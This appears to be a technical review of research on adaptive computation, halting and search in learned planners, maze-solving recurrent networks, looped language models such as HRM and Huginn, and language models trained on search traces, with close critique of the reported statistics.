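Salla and Stepputtis tested AIC on twelve tasks, including simulated robot control, navigation, grid worlds and one language task, with a maximum of eight steps. The agents used 3.3 steps on average. On four control and robotics tasks, they took 31 to 44 per cent less time per decision than a policy that always used eight steps. On the language task, a separately trained agent made 49 per cent fewer refinements, but total time fell by only 7.8 per cent because a large language encoder ran before the first refinement and took most of the time.

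AIC's reward results are less impressive. Its average reward was higher than that of the best fixed depth for each task on seven tasks, lower on four and the same on one. Only three of the seven gains were statistically significant, as were three of the four losses. This comparison is strict because it uses the fixed depth that turned out best on each task. When Salla and Stepputtis instead tuned the fixed policies for the same eight-step limit, AIC had a higher average reward on nine tasks, seven of them significantly, and a lower one on two.

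Two of the deficits are on tasks where the best fixed policy took a single step. On RareEvent, a cube-stacking task with rare misalignments, that policy scored 0.634 and AIC scored 0.592. An AIC agent could in principle have copied it by stopping after one step every time, but training did not produce that solution or an equally good one. However, the separately trained policies also differed in their tuning. On FourRooms, a grid world, AIC did worse than a fixed policy of similar average depth at all twenty combinations of loss weights that Salla and Stepputtis tried.

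### Does the agent think longer where it matters?

Salla and Stepputtis tested whether trained agents spend their extra steps where they need them. They forced the agents' deepest decisions, those at or above the 75th percentile of depth, to stop after one step, and compared this with cutting short an equal number of randomly chosen decisions in the same way. On the nine tasks where AIC had beaten the fixed policy with the same limit, the targeted cuts reduced reward by 0.089 on average and the random cuts by 0.043.

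Much of that difference arises because cutting a deep decision removes more computation. On PickCube, in which a robot arm picks up a cube, a targeted cut removed 4.80 steps on average, compared with 2.47 for a random cut. When Salla and Stepputtis matched the total number of steps removed, the average gap shrank from 0.046 to 0.012. Targeted cuts still did more damage than random cuts on seven of the twelve tasks, and the damage was nearly equal on four others.

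Even the remaining gap could have another explanation. The action output at depth one is trained on decisions where the agent stopped there, so it has had little training in states where the agent usually plans for longer. Forcing the agent to act after one step in those states could hurt performance, even if a policy trained to act after one step would have done well. The test shows that the trained agent depends on its later steps in those states, but not that the states require them.

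Salla and Stepputtis also compared AIC with other stopping methods on seven tasks, including a version of ACT and a method that trained its halting output to predict whether the next refinement would leave the chosen action unchanged. AIC's rewards were within two standard errors of both, except that it did better on a cube-stacking task and the ACT version did better on FourRooms. AIC used the fewest steps of the three on all seven tasks. Training the halting decision on the return therefore seems to save computation more than it improves behaviour.

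The simple rule from the theory, which stops when the predicted gain in value is small, did worse than AIC on all seven tasks. On FourRooms it scored 0.73 against AIC's 0.95. It may have failed because gains in these tasks don't diminish steadily, or because the predictions were unsuitable. AIC trains the value outputs at all depths to predict the same observed return, including at depths where the agent didn't stop, so the differences between them needn't equal the gain from another step. POGP, an earlier method by Salla and colleagues, also stops when predicted gains are small, but it learns those values along the chain of refinements. On four locomotion tasks its returns were about the same as AIC's, though AIC used 22 to 28 per cent fewer steps, so the simple rule can evidently work reasonably well when the predictions are trained for it.

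### Better stopping or better training

AIC differs from a one-step policy in two ways. It learns when to stop, and it trains a value prediction at every depth, which also shapes the representation that the other outputs use. Salla and Stepputtis trained separate agents with each of these components switched on or off. The table shows the agents' average rewards on three tasks.

| Configuration | PickCube | AntMaze | RareEvent |
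|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.421 | 0.451 | 0.558 |
| Value supervision only | 0.434 | 0.458 | 0.589 |
| Learned stopping only | 0.472 | 0.505 | 0.560 |
| Both | 0.488 | 0.518 | 0.591 |

On PickCube and on AntMaze, a navigation task for a simulated four-legged robot, learned stopping contributes most of the improvement. On RareEvent, where AIC had its largest lead over the fixed policy with the same limit, learned stopping adds 0.002 and value supervision adds 0.031. Salla and Stepputtis attribute most of that lead to value supervision. An agent with a halting mechanism can therefore outperform one without it for reasons mostly unrelated to halting.

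The results for the other two tasks don't isolate the effect of choosing when to stop either. Agents without learned stopping always took one step, while agents with it averaged more than three and so used more computation. A separately trained policy that always took four steps scored 0.491 on PickCube and 0.510 on AntMaze. In the main benchmark, AIC scored 0.493 and 0.521 on the same tasks. Always taking four steps therefore achieves most of the gain over a single step. Varying the number of steps has a clear advantage only on AntMaze, where it is small.

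Another experiment has the same difficulty. Salla and Stepputtis trained new agents to imitate recorded behaviour from either a one-step policy or an AIC agent. An AIC network trained on the one-step policy's data always stopped after one step and scored 0.357 on PickCube. An AIC network trained on AIC data averaged 3.3 steps and scored 0.487. A one-step network trained on the same AIC data scored only 0.352, so the data alone didn't produce the gain. The gain could still have come either from taking more steps or from choosing where to take them. To test this, Salla and Stepputtis suggest reassigning the recorded numbers of steps among states while keeping the total the same. If reward fell, the agent's choice of where to think would be responsible.

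### Starting again from nothing

An agent that abandons a plan also loses the work that went into it. *When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models* (Chen, 2026) measured the effect of this loss on a small learned planner for PushT, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a block to a goal position and angle. The planner improves a sequence of actions over several updates, the agent carries out the first few, and the next round of planning starts from the rest of the sequence. The planner succeeded in 140 of 216 trials when it kept the plan, and in 63 when Chen erased the plan between rounds. The trials covered only 24 scenes, each with three world models and three planning horizons, but the drop of 36 percentage points is well outside the uncertainty that Chen reports. The result shows how much this planner relies on earlier rounds, but not that keeping a plan is always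 better, because the control discarded good and bad plans alike, whereas the Thinker agent tends to discard the bad ones.

Further updates to a retained plan can also do harm. In a second experiment, Chen returned to the same point in 16 trials and gave the planner 4, 8 or 12 updates for that one round. The agent then succeeded in 9, 8 and 7 trials respectively. All the changes in outcome occurred in a single scene, so the trend means little. In that scene, with one of the world models, four updates produced a plan with a predicted cost of 19.7, and the agent succeeded. Eight updates cut the predicted cost to 10.3, but the agent failed. An agent that used predicted cost to measure the benefit of further planning would have judged the four extra updates worthwhile.

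## Networks read at every iteration: maze solvers and a looped language model

Researchers need a probe to read the Sokoban network's plan because the network outputs only its next move. Other networks apply one block of layers repeatedly and can produce a complete answer after any pass. Researchers can therefore see how the answer forms and changes, and what it would have been if the network had stopped sooner.

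### Filling dead ends

Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, trained a recurrent convolutional network on images of 9×9 mazes. An input layer p turns the maze x into a grid of features, a block r updates the grid m times, and an output layer h estimates whether each square lies on the route from start to goal:

f(x; m) = h(rᵐ(p(x)))

The network is trained on finished solutions without being shown how to find them. Raising m after training lets the same weights solve much larger mazes.

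The training mazes contain no loops, so exactly one route joins any two squares. The output of such a network over 40 passes on a 33×33 maze suggests that it finds this route by elimination, roughly as follows:

1. It marks the start and the goal positive. It marks every other open square with walls on three sides negative, because a route can't pass through a dead end.
2. On each pass, the marks spread to neighbouring squares along the corridors.
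3. At a junction, they wait until marks have arrived along every corridor but one.
4. If all of these marks are negative, the junction becomes negative and the negative mark continues along the last corridor. If one is positive, the junction becomes positive and the positive mark continues.

Without loops, the waiting always ends. The positive marks from the two ends meet, and everything off the route is negative.

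Suppose a wrong turn leads to a fork with arms of 3 and 10 squares, and marks advance one square per pass. Both arms fill from their far ends at the same time, so the short arm is full after about 3 passes and the long one after about 10. The filling then moves on towards the main route. A depth-first search that took this turn would walk down both arms and back in 26 steps. The network needs fewer passes because it fills all the dead ends in parallel.

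It also removes bad routes without trying them, as dead-end filling did in the small maze. A square becomes negative because of the walls and marks around it, whereas in the Sokoban network a square becomes negative because a path through it has failed.

### Testing the account on mazes with loops

Every correct algorithm gives the same output on a maze with a single route, so correct answers there can't confirm that a network fills dead ends. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, therefore tested Bansal and colleagues' trained network on mazes with loops. Dead-end filling fails on these mazes because a loop has no dead end, so all its squares stay open. Depth-first or breadth-first search would still return a single route.

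The network left the loops in its answers. Its output matched that of a dead-end filling program on 98.8 per cent of 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops, and the matches included mazes that both got wrong. This is good evidence that the network doesn't try out routes, although the comparison covers only final outputs, not the order in which squares fill.

But the network's match with dead-end filling depends on where the route starts. In every training maze, the start was at the end of a corridor. When Knutson and colleagues allowed the start to have several open neighbours, accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100 to 72 per cent, although dead-end filling would have solved these mazes. Accuracy fell further as the number of exits from the start increased, but the errors showed no other clear pattern. The network has therefore learned something that matches dead-end filling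 under certain conditions, rather than the general algorithm.

Opening 1 per cent of the walls in the training mazes to create loops greatly raised accuracy across the whole range of test mazes. However, the retrained networks performed less well on larger mazes, and Knutson and colleagues could not identify the algorithm these networks used.

### Running too long

Earlier networks of this type improved with extra passes up to a point, but then their answers got much worse, which Bansal and colleagues call "overthinking". They suspected that the features gradually lost information about the maze, and that training with a fixed number of passes let the network learn behaviour tied to particular passes.

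They made two changes. The first, which they call recall, feeds the original maze into every pass, so that each update becomes

φₙ = r([φₙ₋₁, x])

where φ is the grid of features. The second changes the training. The network runs for a random number of passes, and training then treats the resulting features as a fresh starting point and rewards the network for reaching the solution within a further random number of passes. This gives it practice at improving partial solutions without knowing how many passes came before.

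With both changes, networks trained on 9×9 mazes solved 97 per cent of 59×59 mazes on average. Without the new training they solved 83 per cent, and without recall they failed at this size. On 100 mazes of 201×201 squares, the improved network solved 74, and in 20 of the others it got only one pixel wrong.

Bansal and colleagues also interfered with networks that had already solved a 13×13 maze. When they set all the features to zero after 50 passes, a network with recall solved the maze again. When they moved the goal two steps closer to the start, the network corrected its answer within a few passes. Dead-end filling would explain why the correction was so fast, because the old goal becomes the end of a two-square stub.

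A third experiment is harder to explain in this way. Bansal and colleagues replaced the network's features with those from a different maze, and the network returned to the solution of the maze it was receiving as input. The new features must have marked many squares on the correct route as closed. A program that only closes squares would never reopen them, so the network must be able to reopen squares it has marked as closed. It also seems less likely to keep an earlier solution than the Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied, which sometimes kept a stored route after a shorter one had opened.

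Bansal and colleagues concluded that their networks need no stopping rule because they converge to a fixed point, where another pass leaves the features unchanged. Knutson and colleagues ran the same network for 3,400 passes on 100 mazes of each size and examined the last 400 passes. The features reached a fixed point on 15 of the 9×9 mazes and on none of the larger ones, up to 59×59. On most mazes of every size, the features alternated between two states, yet the answers were correct. A second network, trained to reach the same end state from any starting point, always converged but made mistakes on large mazes.

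A settled hidden state is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct answer. A common halting rule stops a network once its features change by less than a set amount between passes. If the features alternate between two states, that rule never stops the network, but a rule that compares successive answers would. Extra passes did this network no harm on mazes like those it was trained on, as Bansal and colleagues said, but someone still has to choose enough passes for the size of the maze.

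### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model's halting output

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a small transformer with 27 million parameters that can vary its number of passes. It maintains two hidden states and updates one more often than the other. After each round of updates, called a segment, it produces a complete answer and decides whether to halt, with a limit of 16 segments.

Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, explain how the halting output learns. After segment m, the network estimates the value of halting and the value of continuing. Training pulls these estimates towards two targets:

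G_halt = 1 if the current answer is entirely correct, and 0 otherwise

G_continue = the larger of the two values estimated after segment m + 1

The network halts when the first estimate exceeds the second. These targets do not penalize additional segments, whereas Salla and Stepputtis used a depth penalty. If the network has solved a puzzle and will keep the solution, both targets are close to 1, so small errors in the estimates determine whether it stops. Halting is clearly better only when another segment would probably make a correct answer wrong.

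The paper that introduced the network, *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), reports that halting gave about the same accuracy as running a fixed number of segments, while using far fewer segments on average. Ge and colleagues found that the released evaluation code does not use the halting output and almost always runs the maximum number of segments. When they used this output to stop the network during testing, accuracy was no better than with the maximum. Both results can hold if the halting output saves computation without improving the answers.

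Overthinking also occurs in this network on puzzles that are too easy. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, tested it on Sudokus with only one row or one cell left blank. It often found the solution within the first few segments and then overwrote it. Its answer stayed stable on only about 75 per cent of these puzzles, and it never solved some puzzles with a single blank cell. On the very hard Sudokus it was trained to solve, it kept a correct answer once it had one.

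Adding partly completed copies of the training puzzles removed these failures and raised accuracy on hard puzzles from 55.0 to 59.9 per cent. This resembles Bansal and colleagues' training method, which also gives a network practice at problems that are already nearly solved.

### Gradual refinement or sudden jumps

Averaged over many Sudokus, the HRM's error falls smoothly from segment to segment. Ren and Liu found a different pattern in single puzzles. The error often stays at much the same level for many segments, then drops to zero within one or two. During the plateau, the hidden state lingers near a wrong answer that breaks few of the rules. Ren and Liu measure this with

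E = Σᵤ Σ_d max(0, count(d, u) − 1)

where u runs over the rows, columns and boxes, and count(d, u) is the number of times digit d appears in u. In one puzzle that they mapped in detail, E rises slightly on the way from the wrong answer to the right one before it falls to zero. A process that reduced E at every step could therefore get stuck. Ren and Liu say that the network appears to be "guessing", but they stop short of claiming that it minimises E.

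Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, describe the same network as refining its answer iteratively. Freezing the state that carries the Sudoku solution lowered the share of correct cells by 9.1 percentage points when done near the start, and by less when done later. But these losses are averages over 1,000 puzzles. If each puzzle jumped to its solution at a different segment, later freezing would interrupt fewer jumps, and the average loss would decline just as gradually. So the experiment doesn't count against Ren and Liu's observation.

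The jumps revise an answer, but it isn't clear that they involve backtracking. A conventional Sudoku solver enters a digit, follows its consequences and, when it reaches a contradiction, removes digits back to the last choice. Ren and Liu follow the hidden state in two dimensions, which can't show whether the network does anything similar. Recording which cells change during a jump would help. Backtracking should change only the cells that depended on the wrong choice, whereas a fresh guess could change any cell.

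To backtrack from a contradiction, the network would also have to detect it. Rodrigues and Kang trained linear probes that predicted, with about 88 per cent accuracy, whether a digit repeated one in its row, column or box. But removing the probes' directions from the activations changed the network's answers no more than removing random directions did. There is therefore no direct evidence that a detected conflict causes the answer to change, though the network might use representations of the same conflicts in other directions.

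Reading the HRM's answer after every segment misses most of the solving process on 30×30 mazes. Rodrigues and Kang found a valid path in 24.7 per cent of the first answers and 88.7 per cent of the second, and the figure then levelled off near 93 per cent. Attention lets a transformer combine information from the whole maze within one segment, whereas a convolutional network has to pass it between neighbouring squares. The HRM is therefore likely to try and reject any wrong route between two readings.

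Ren and Liu also used the halting output to filter answers. They ran ten copies of the network, saved at different points in training, on several versions of each Sudoku with the digits relabelled. They discarded runs that never halted and took a majority vote among the rest. Together with the partly completed training puzzles, this raised accuracy from 55.0 to 96.9 per cent. The vote probably accounts for much of the gain, so the figure doesn't show how well the halting output detects wrong answers.

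### Answer reversals in Huginn

Huginn-0125 is a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters. Its first two layers encode the text, its middle four repeat, and its last two turn the result into a prediction of the next word. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, read its prediction after every pass. If R is the repeated block and C the final part, then

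hᵢ = R(hᵢ₋₁) and pᵢ = softmax(C(hᵢ))

where hᵢ is the hidden state after pass i and pᵢ is the prediction that the model would give if it stopped there. Huginn's training used random numbers of passes, so its final layers have learned to read the state after any of them.

Cui and Ye wrote 260 questions with four answer choices each, and ran the model for 30 passes on each question in 25 answer orders. When the model is asked how starfish are classified, "fish" leads at first and "echinoderm" later overtakes it.

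The study counts a run as backtracking if one answer leads for at least three consecutive passes, a different answer later leads for at least three, and that second answer is the final one. Reversals occurred in 32 per cent of runs, a figure that depends on this rule. In 72 per cent of reversals, the model left the wrong answer worded most like the question. In 22 per cent it left the second most similar wrong answer, and in 6 per cent the least similar. The model ended on the correct answer in 52 per cent of reversals.

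Cui and Ye compare the 72 per cent with a chance level of 25 per cent, based on four options. But their three figures cover only the three wrong answers and add up to 100 per cent, so chance is 33 per cent. The result is still far above chance, but it may show only that the model usually starts with the most similar wrong answer, since an answer must lead before the model can abandon it. Checking this would require knowing how often that answer also leads early in runs without a reversal.

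A model that drops a wrong answer and picks at random among the other three would be right a third of the time. Reversals reach the correct answer 52 per cent of the time, which is better than chance, but nearly half exchange one wrong answer for another.

### Do the reversals help?

Cui and Ye report that accuracy was 34 per cent higher in runs with a reversal, and say that the model is more accurate because it revises. Under their rule, the answer adopted in a reversal is the final answer, so accuracy in these runs should be 52 per cent. If the gap is in percentage points, accuracy in the other runs was only 18 per cent, which is worse than guessing. If the gap is relative, accuracy in those runs was about 39 per cent, which seems more likely.

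On either reading, the comparison is between different runs, and often different questions. Runs without a reversal include those in which the model had not learned the right answer and kept a wrong one throughout. Reversals may occur mostly on questions where the model has learned the answer but a similar-sounding option ranks higher at first. What the model has learned would then explain both the reversal and the success.

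Comparing answers within a run would be fairer. If every abandoned answer was wrong, stopping just before the reversal would have scored zero on these runs, while continuing scored 52 per cent. But this comparison is complete only if Huginn never held the correct answer for three passes and then settled on a wrong one. Such cases are possible, since the HRM overwrites correct answers on easy Sudokus, and Cui and Ye may have left them out of their table. Plotting the accuracy of all runs after each of the 30 passes would show whether the later passes help on balance.

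Cui and Ye state in their abstract that the model explores 54 per cent less on easy questions, but the correct figure is 35 per cent. They made an easy version of each question by replacing the wrong answers with unrelated ones, and they count exploration as over once the prediction barely changes for three consecutive passes. By this measure, the model explored for 54 per cent more passes on the original questions, so the easy versions took 1/1.54, or 65 per cent, as many. The measure counts slow, steady movement towards a single answer as exploration.

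In a third version, no option was correct, and the probabilities stayed spread across the options through all 30 passes. Every run lasted 30 passes whatever the model found, so the result concerns the model's confidence and provides no evidence about halting. Cui and Ye nevertheless describe this as a search that ends only when it finds something.

### A changed answer and a changed plan

Even a helpful reversal in Huginn isn't backtracking in the sense used for Sokoban. The readout shows probabilities for four given answers. It contains no sequence of actions, partial path or earlier choice to which the model could return.

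A reversal also needn't involve detecting an error. Suppose support for "fish" jumps to 2 on the first pass and stays there, while support for "echinoderm" grows by 0.25 on each pass. "Echinoderm" takes the lead after the eighth pass, although nothing has evaluated or rejected "fish". Cui and Ye suggest that a quick match by similarity is followed by a slower process that verifies and corrects it. Their data fit equally well with a slower process that only retrieves the right answer.

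The questions with no correct option could help separate these explanations. If the model rejects "fish" because it is wrong, "fish" should lose its lead even when "echinoderm" isn't an option. If "fish" loses its lead only because "echinoderm" overtakes it, "fish" should usually stay ahead when "echinoderm" is missing. The high average uncertainty that Cui and Ye report doesn't show which explanation is right, because an answer can keep a narrow lead while the probabilities remain spread out.

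Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for step-by-step reasoning in the same model and found little. They gave it arithmetic problems such as 2 × 3 + 1 and told it to answer immediately. If it worked in steps, the intermediate result, 6, should become a likely output before the final result, 7. On 67 questions that the model answered correctly, both rose quickly during the early passes, with no clear delay between them. In most examples, the two switched order at around the sixth pass. Lu and colleagues suggest this could be a re-evaluation, but they didn't investigate it.

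They also found that the readout depends heavily on the layer and the decoding method. After the last of the four repeated layers, a direct projection onto the vocabulary gave unrelated words such as "friendships", while the model's own final layers gave numbers. After the first repeated layer, the pattern was reversed. This doesn't invalidate Cui and Ye's readings, because they applied the final layers where those layers normally operate. The readings show which answer the model would give at that moment, but much of the computation behind it may not be visible.

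More passes also helped little on harder problems. Without written reasoning, Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 3.11 per cent with 4 passes to 4.93 per cent with 32, then levelled off. With written reasoning, it reached 24.87 per cent under the stricter of two scoring methods. If Huginn can correct itself without writing out its reasoning, this ability contributes little on problems that require several steps.

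An intervention could show what the hidden states contribute, and *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) describes one on other models that reason in hidden states. Each problem requires following eight links, and the two problems in a pair have different connections at a chosen depth and therefore different answers. The experimenters copy the hidden state from one problem into the other at a given step, let the model continue, and check whether it now gives the first problem's answer. If the model works forward through the links, copying an early state should change the answer for pairs that differ near the start, while pairs that differ deeper should require copying a later state. The paper concludes that one of its models may carry out a "soft" forward search, in which a single step covers more than one link.

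That result concerns how a search advances, but the same method could be used to study Huginn's reversals. An experimenter could take two runs on the same question, one in which "fish" stays ahead and one in which "echinoderm" later overtakes it, and swap their hidden states while "fish" still leads in both. If the reversal then occurred in the other run, its cause would already have been present in the hidden state before the answer changed. Editing parts of that state could then show whether the cause is evidence against "fish" or growing support for "echinoderm".

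## Language models that write their search down

Huginn's answers change in its hidden states, with no record of the steps in between. Researchers can get such a record by training a language model on traces, the written logs of a known search algorithm. The model then writes a similar trace before or along with its answer, including failed paths, returns to earlier choices and new attempts. A program can check each line against the algorithm's rules, but it is harder to determine whether those lines produce the answer.

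### Countdown as text

In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) used a number game called Countdown. The player must combine four numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division to reach a target, using each number once. Every operation replaces two numbers with one, so a solution takes three operations. The player chooses from six pairs at first, then three, then one, with four possible operations each time, which gives 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 possible sequences.

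The traces record the numbers still available, each operation tried, each move to another node of the search tree and each comparison with the target. They leave out the algorithm's estimates of how promising a node is and its reasons for skipping one. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives a small example with the numbers 2, 3 and 5 and a target of 10. Shortened, the depth-first trace runs as follows:

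1. Start with [2, 3, 5].
2. Try 2 × 5 = 10, leaving [3, 10].
3. Try 3 + 10 = 13. No solution.
4. Go back to [3, 10] and try 10 − 3 = 7. No solution.
5. Go back to [2, 3, 5] and try 2 × 3 = 6, leaving [5, 6].
6. Try 5 + 6 = 11, then 6 − 5 = 1. No solution.
7. Go back to [2, 3, 5] and try 2 + 3 = 5, leaving [5, 5].
8. Try 5 + 5 = 10. Goal reached.

This is backtracking in the strict sense. A failed branch stays in the text and can influence everything the model writes afterwards, whereas the Sokoban network erases a failed path.

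However, counting every written move to another node would overstate how often a model backtracks, because a breadth-first search moves to the next node whether or not the last one failed. Gandhi and colleagues generated their traces with 12 search strategies, and the settings they list imply that ten of these were breadth-first. Their sample trace moves to a new node six times and reaches its target without meeting a dead end.

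### Agreement with the source algorithms

Gandhi and colleagues trained a model with 250 million parameters on 500,000 search traces, of which only 57 per cent reached the target. They trained a second model on optimal solutions to all 500,000 problems. On new sets of numbers, the first model solved 51.27 per cent of problems, compared with 25.73 per cent for the second. The first model made about two arithmetic errors per trace, but it jumped to a nonexistent node less than once per hundred traces.

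They measured agreement with the source algorithms in two ways. One is the correlation between the problems that the model solves and those that an algorithm solves. The other compares the states that two searches visit:

|T₁ ∩ T₂| / max(|T₁|, |T₂|)

where T₁ and T₂ are the two sets of states. The model's average overlap was highest, at 0.57, with a depth-first strategy and lowest, at 0.27, with a breadth-first one. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that it doesn't predominantly use any one strategy from its training data.

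The overlap score ignores the order in which states are visited, and that order matters most for backtracking. A depth-first and a breadth-first search that both explored the whole tree would score 1. The score also falls when one search finishes sooner. If one search succeeds after 30 states and another visits the same 30 and then 45 more, they score 0.4. A middling score therefore can't show whether the model backtracks at the points where the algorithm would.

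Gandhi and colleagues trained the model further, either on its own successful traces or with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct, short traces. Both methods raised accuracy to about 56 per cent and reduced the average number of states in a successful trace from 75 to about 65. The improved models also solved about 4 per cent of a set of problems that none of the 12 strategies the model originally learned from had solved. But retraining on successful traces tripled the rate of jumps to nonexistent nodes, from 0.008 to 0.024 per trace. The retraining data included any trace with a correct solution, even if it had illegal steps elsewhere.

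### Traces shorter than those of A*

Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A\**, trained transformers on traces of A\* search in mazes and small Sokoban levels (seven-by-seven grids with two boxes, compared with four in Boxoban). In a maze trace, the line "create 0 1 c1 c2" means A\* has added square (0, 1) to its list of candidates, 1 step from the start and an estimated 2 steps from the goal. A "close" line in the same format means A\* has selected that square and will examine its neighbours next. The finished plan comes after the trace.

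This format has no line for a failure or a return. When A* switches paths, usually the only sign is that the next square it closes is not adjacent to the last one. As in any A* search, many of these switches are revisions without backtracking.

Given enough training data, the models copied a deterministic version of A* without a mistake on more than 90 per cent of test mazes, writing thousands of tokens (the units in which a language model reads and writes) for each. In Sokoban, a 45-million-parameter model found optimal plans for 90.8 per cent of levels when trained on traces and 86.8 per cent when trained on plans alone.

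Lehnert and colleagues then shortened the traces. They trained a model on traces from a version of A* that breaks ties at random, so that the model would write different traces for the same level. For each training level, they sampled 32 traces from the model and kept the shortest if it ended in an optimal plan and was shorter than the original. They fine-tuned the model on the resulting set and ran this cycle three times. The final model, called Searchformer, found optimal plans for 93.7 per cent of test levels. On levels it solved optimally, its traces were on average 26.8 per cent shorter than those of A*.

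Searchformer's shorter traces are weak evidence for Lehnert and colleagues' conclusion that it found a more efficient way to search, though they may be right. With the estimates used here, A* must close every position whose f is below the cost of the best solution, since any of them might lead to a better one. It has a choice only among positions whose f equals that cost. A model could shorten its trace by learning which of those tied positions lead to the goal, or by leaving out positions that A* must examine and still printing an optimal plan. The filter checked the plan and counted the tokens, so it would have kept both kinds of trace.

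### One long search or many short attempts

Gandhi and colleagues compared a model that could try dozens of states with one that had a single attempt. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) made the comparison at equal computation. They trained a backtracking model on depth-first search traces, including the dead ends, and a direct model on only the correct paths from those traces. The backtracking model writes one long search, while the direct model writes many short solutions independently. Qin and colleagues count a problem as solved if any of these solutions is correct.

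They estimate the cost of writing N sequences of T tokens as

N · L · (F·T + d·T(T + 1)/2)

where L is the number of layers, d is their width and F is the fixed cost per token in each layer. The last term grows with the square of the length because each new token draws on all the earlier ones. For their 17-million-parameter Countdown model, the formula makes one trace of 4,096 tokens about 40 per cent more expensive than eight solutions of 512 tokens. Length is therefore a handicap for the backtracking model, but a modest one.

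In Countdown, the direct model won at every level of computation. In hard Sudoku, the backtracking model won.

Much of the Countdown result comes from the backtracking model imitating depth-first search. In the small trace above, adding the three numbers gives the target, yet a model trained on it learns to write two failed branches first. Qin and colleagues found that their backtracking model made more mistakes on the problems where depth-first search had made more. The direct model solved most of its problems within ten attempts. Depth-first search had solved only 57 per cent of the training problems, and the backtracking model, at its full length, solved 102 of 200 test problems. Making the backtracking model larger didn't help. In Sudoku, the traces reached a solution for nearly every puzzle, so imitating them didn't limit the model in this way, and larger backtracking models did better.

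The traces also make the model write down steps that it could compute internally. Qin and colleagues left one step out of each search path and retrained the model, which then solved 124 of the 200 problems, close to the direct model's score. It solved 41 problems that the original had missed and failed on 19 that the original had solved.

The two games also differ in depth. A Countdown solution has three steps, while a hard Sudoku has 50 to 60 cells to fill. On a deep problem, each independent attempt discards everything the last one got right, while backtracking keeps the steps before the mistake. Qin and colleagues tested the effect of depth by chaining two Countdown problems together, which shrank and sometimes reversed the direct model's lead. When they made the Sudokus shallower by filling in ten more cells of each, the backtracking model's lead shrank for models with 38 million parameters,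 but the result for smaller models was unclear.

The direct model's success in Countdown depends on a perfect checker that picks out its correct attempts. When Qin and colleagues took its most common answer instead, accuracy fell to about that of a single attempt. Such a checker is easy to build for Countdown but not for many other problems.

Qin and colleagues narrowed the gap with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. After this training, the backtracking model reached nearly 70 per cent accuracy, well above the search that had produced its training data. The problems it solved also overlapped less with those that depth-first search solved with the same number of mistakes, so a model can search better while matching its source algorithm less closely. The direct model did better on its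 first attempt, but its attempts became so similar that extra samples added little.

### Right answers after irrelevant traces

So far, models trained on written searches have been more accurate than models trained on solutions alone, at least when each model gets one attempt. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) gives the best reason not to infer from this that a model reaches its answer by carrying out the steps it writes.

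Researchers trained models with about 380 million parameters on traces of A* search on 30×30 mazes and built a program that replays each trace. The program rejects a trace at its first illegal step, such as entering a wall or closing a square that isn't on the list of candidates. It also rejects a trace if the printed plan differs from the one the search would give. No comparable check exists for the ordinary prose of a model like DeepSeek's R1, because its sentences have no agreed formal meaning.

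Valmeekam and colleagues then shuffled the traces among the training mazes, so that each maze kept its correct plan but got the trace of a search through a different maze. The table shows the percentage of correct plans on new mazes of the training type and on cave-like mazes that none of the models had trained on. Mazes made by Wilson's algorithm have no loops, while those with randomly placed walls may have them.

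| Training data | Same type of maze | Cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson, plans only | 10.0 | 0.1 |
| Wilson, matching traces | 79.9 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3 | 11.7 |
| Random walls, matching traces | 56.2 | 62.1 |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 89.1 | 95.4 |

The models trained on swapped traces wrote no valid traces, yet they usually did better than models trained on matching traces. A search through another maze contains nothing about the route through this one, so these models must work out the route in their activations. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that adding a trace to the prompt makes a correct plan more likely, whatever the trace contains. Irrelevant tokens also give the network more computation before it answers, much as thinking steps give a DRC more ticks.

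Reinforcement learning can make a model's correct plans less likely to have valid traces. When Valmeekam and colleagues used GRPO to reward correct plans, the accuracy of the random-wall model with matching traces rose from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, but the share of its correct plans with a valid trace fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent. That share barely changed for the Wilson model. *Position* (2025), from the same group, argues that there is little reason to expect training that rewards only the outcome to produce more valid traces.

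Valmeekam and colleagues also replayed traces from the maze models trained by Lehnert and colleagues, and found that many correct plans followed invalid traces. They did not check the shortened Sokoban traces, so it remains unclear whether Searchformer saves steps by searching better or by leaving steps out.

### Does a model use a trace that fits?

The swapped traces show that a trace can raise accuracy without describing how the model finds its answer. A model trained on matching traces could still use its traces, since the two models may solve mazes differently.

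Valmeekam and colleagues' figures imply a strong correlation between valid traces and correct plans, although they report a "pronounced lack of correlation". For the random-wall model with matching traces, pooled over five test sets of 1,000 mazes, about 97 per cent of the error-free traces came with a correct plan, compared with about 10 per cent of the others. Part of this difference arises because their checker counts a mismatch between trace and plan as an error. If all those mismatched traces are counted as valid instead, the figures are at least 83 per cent for valid traces and at most 11 per cent for the others. The correlation doesn't prove that the trace produces the plan, because the model could get both right when a maze is easy.

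They also found that the share of correct plans with a valid trace fell on harder mazes, from 93.2 per cent where A* takes up to 1,000 tokens to 51.8 per cent where it takes 4,000 to 4,500. But a single error makes a whole trace invalid, and longer traces have more chances for error. If the easiest group averages 500 tokens, a constant error rate per token would predict about 55 per cent for the hardest group. An error on a branch away from the route also needn't affect the plan, so a model could still be using many of the traces that the checker rejects.

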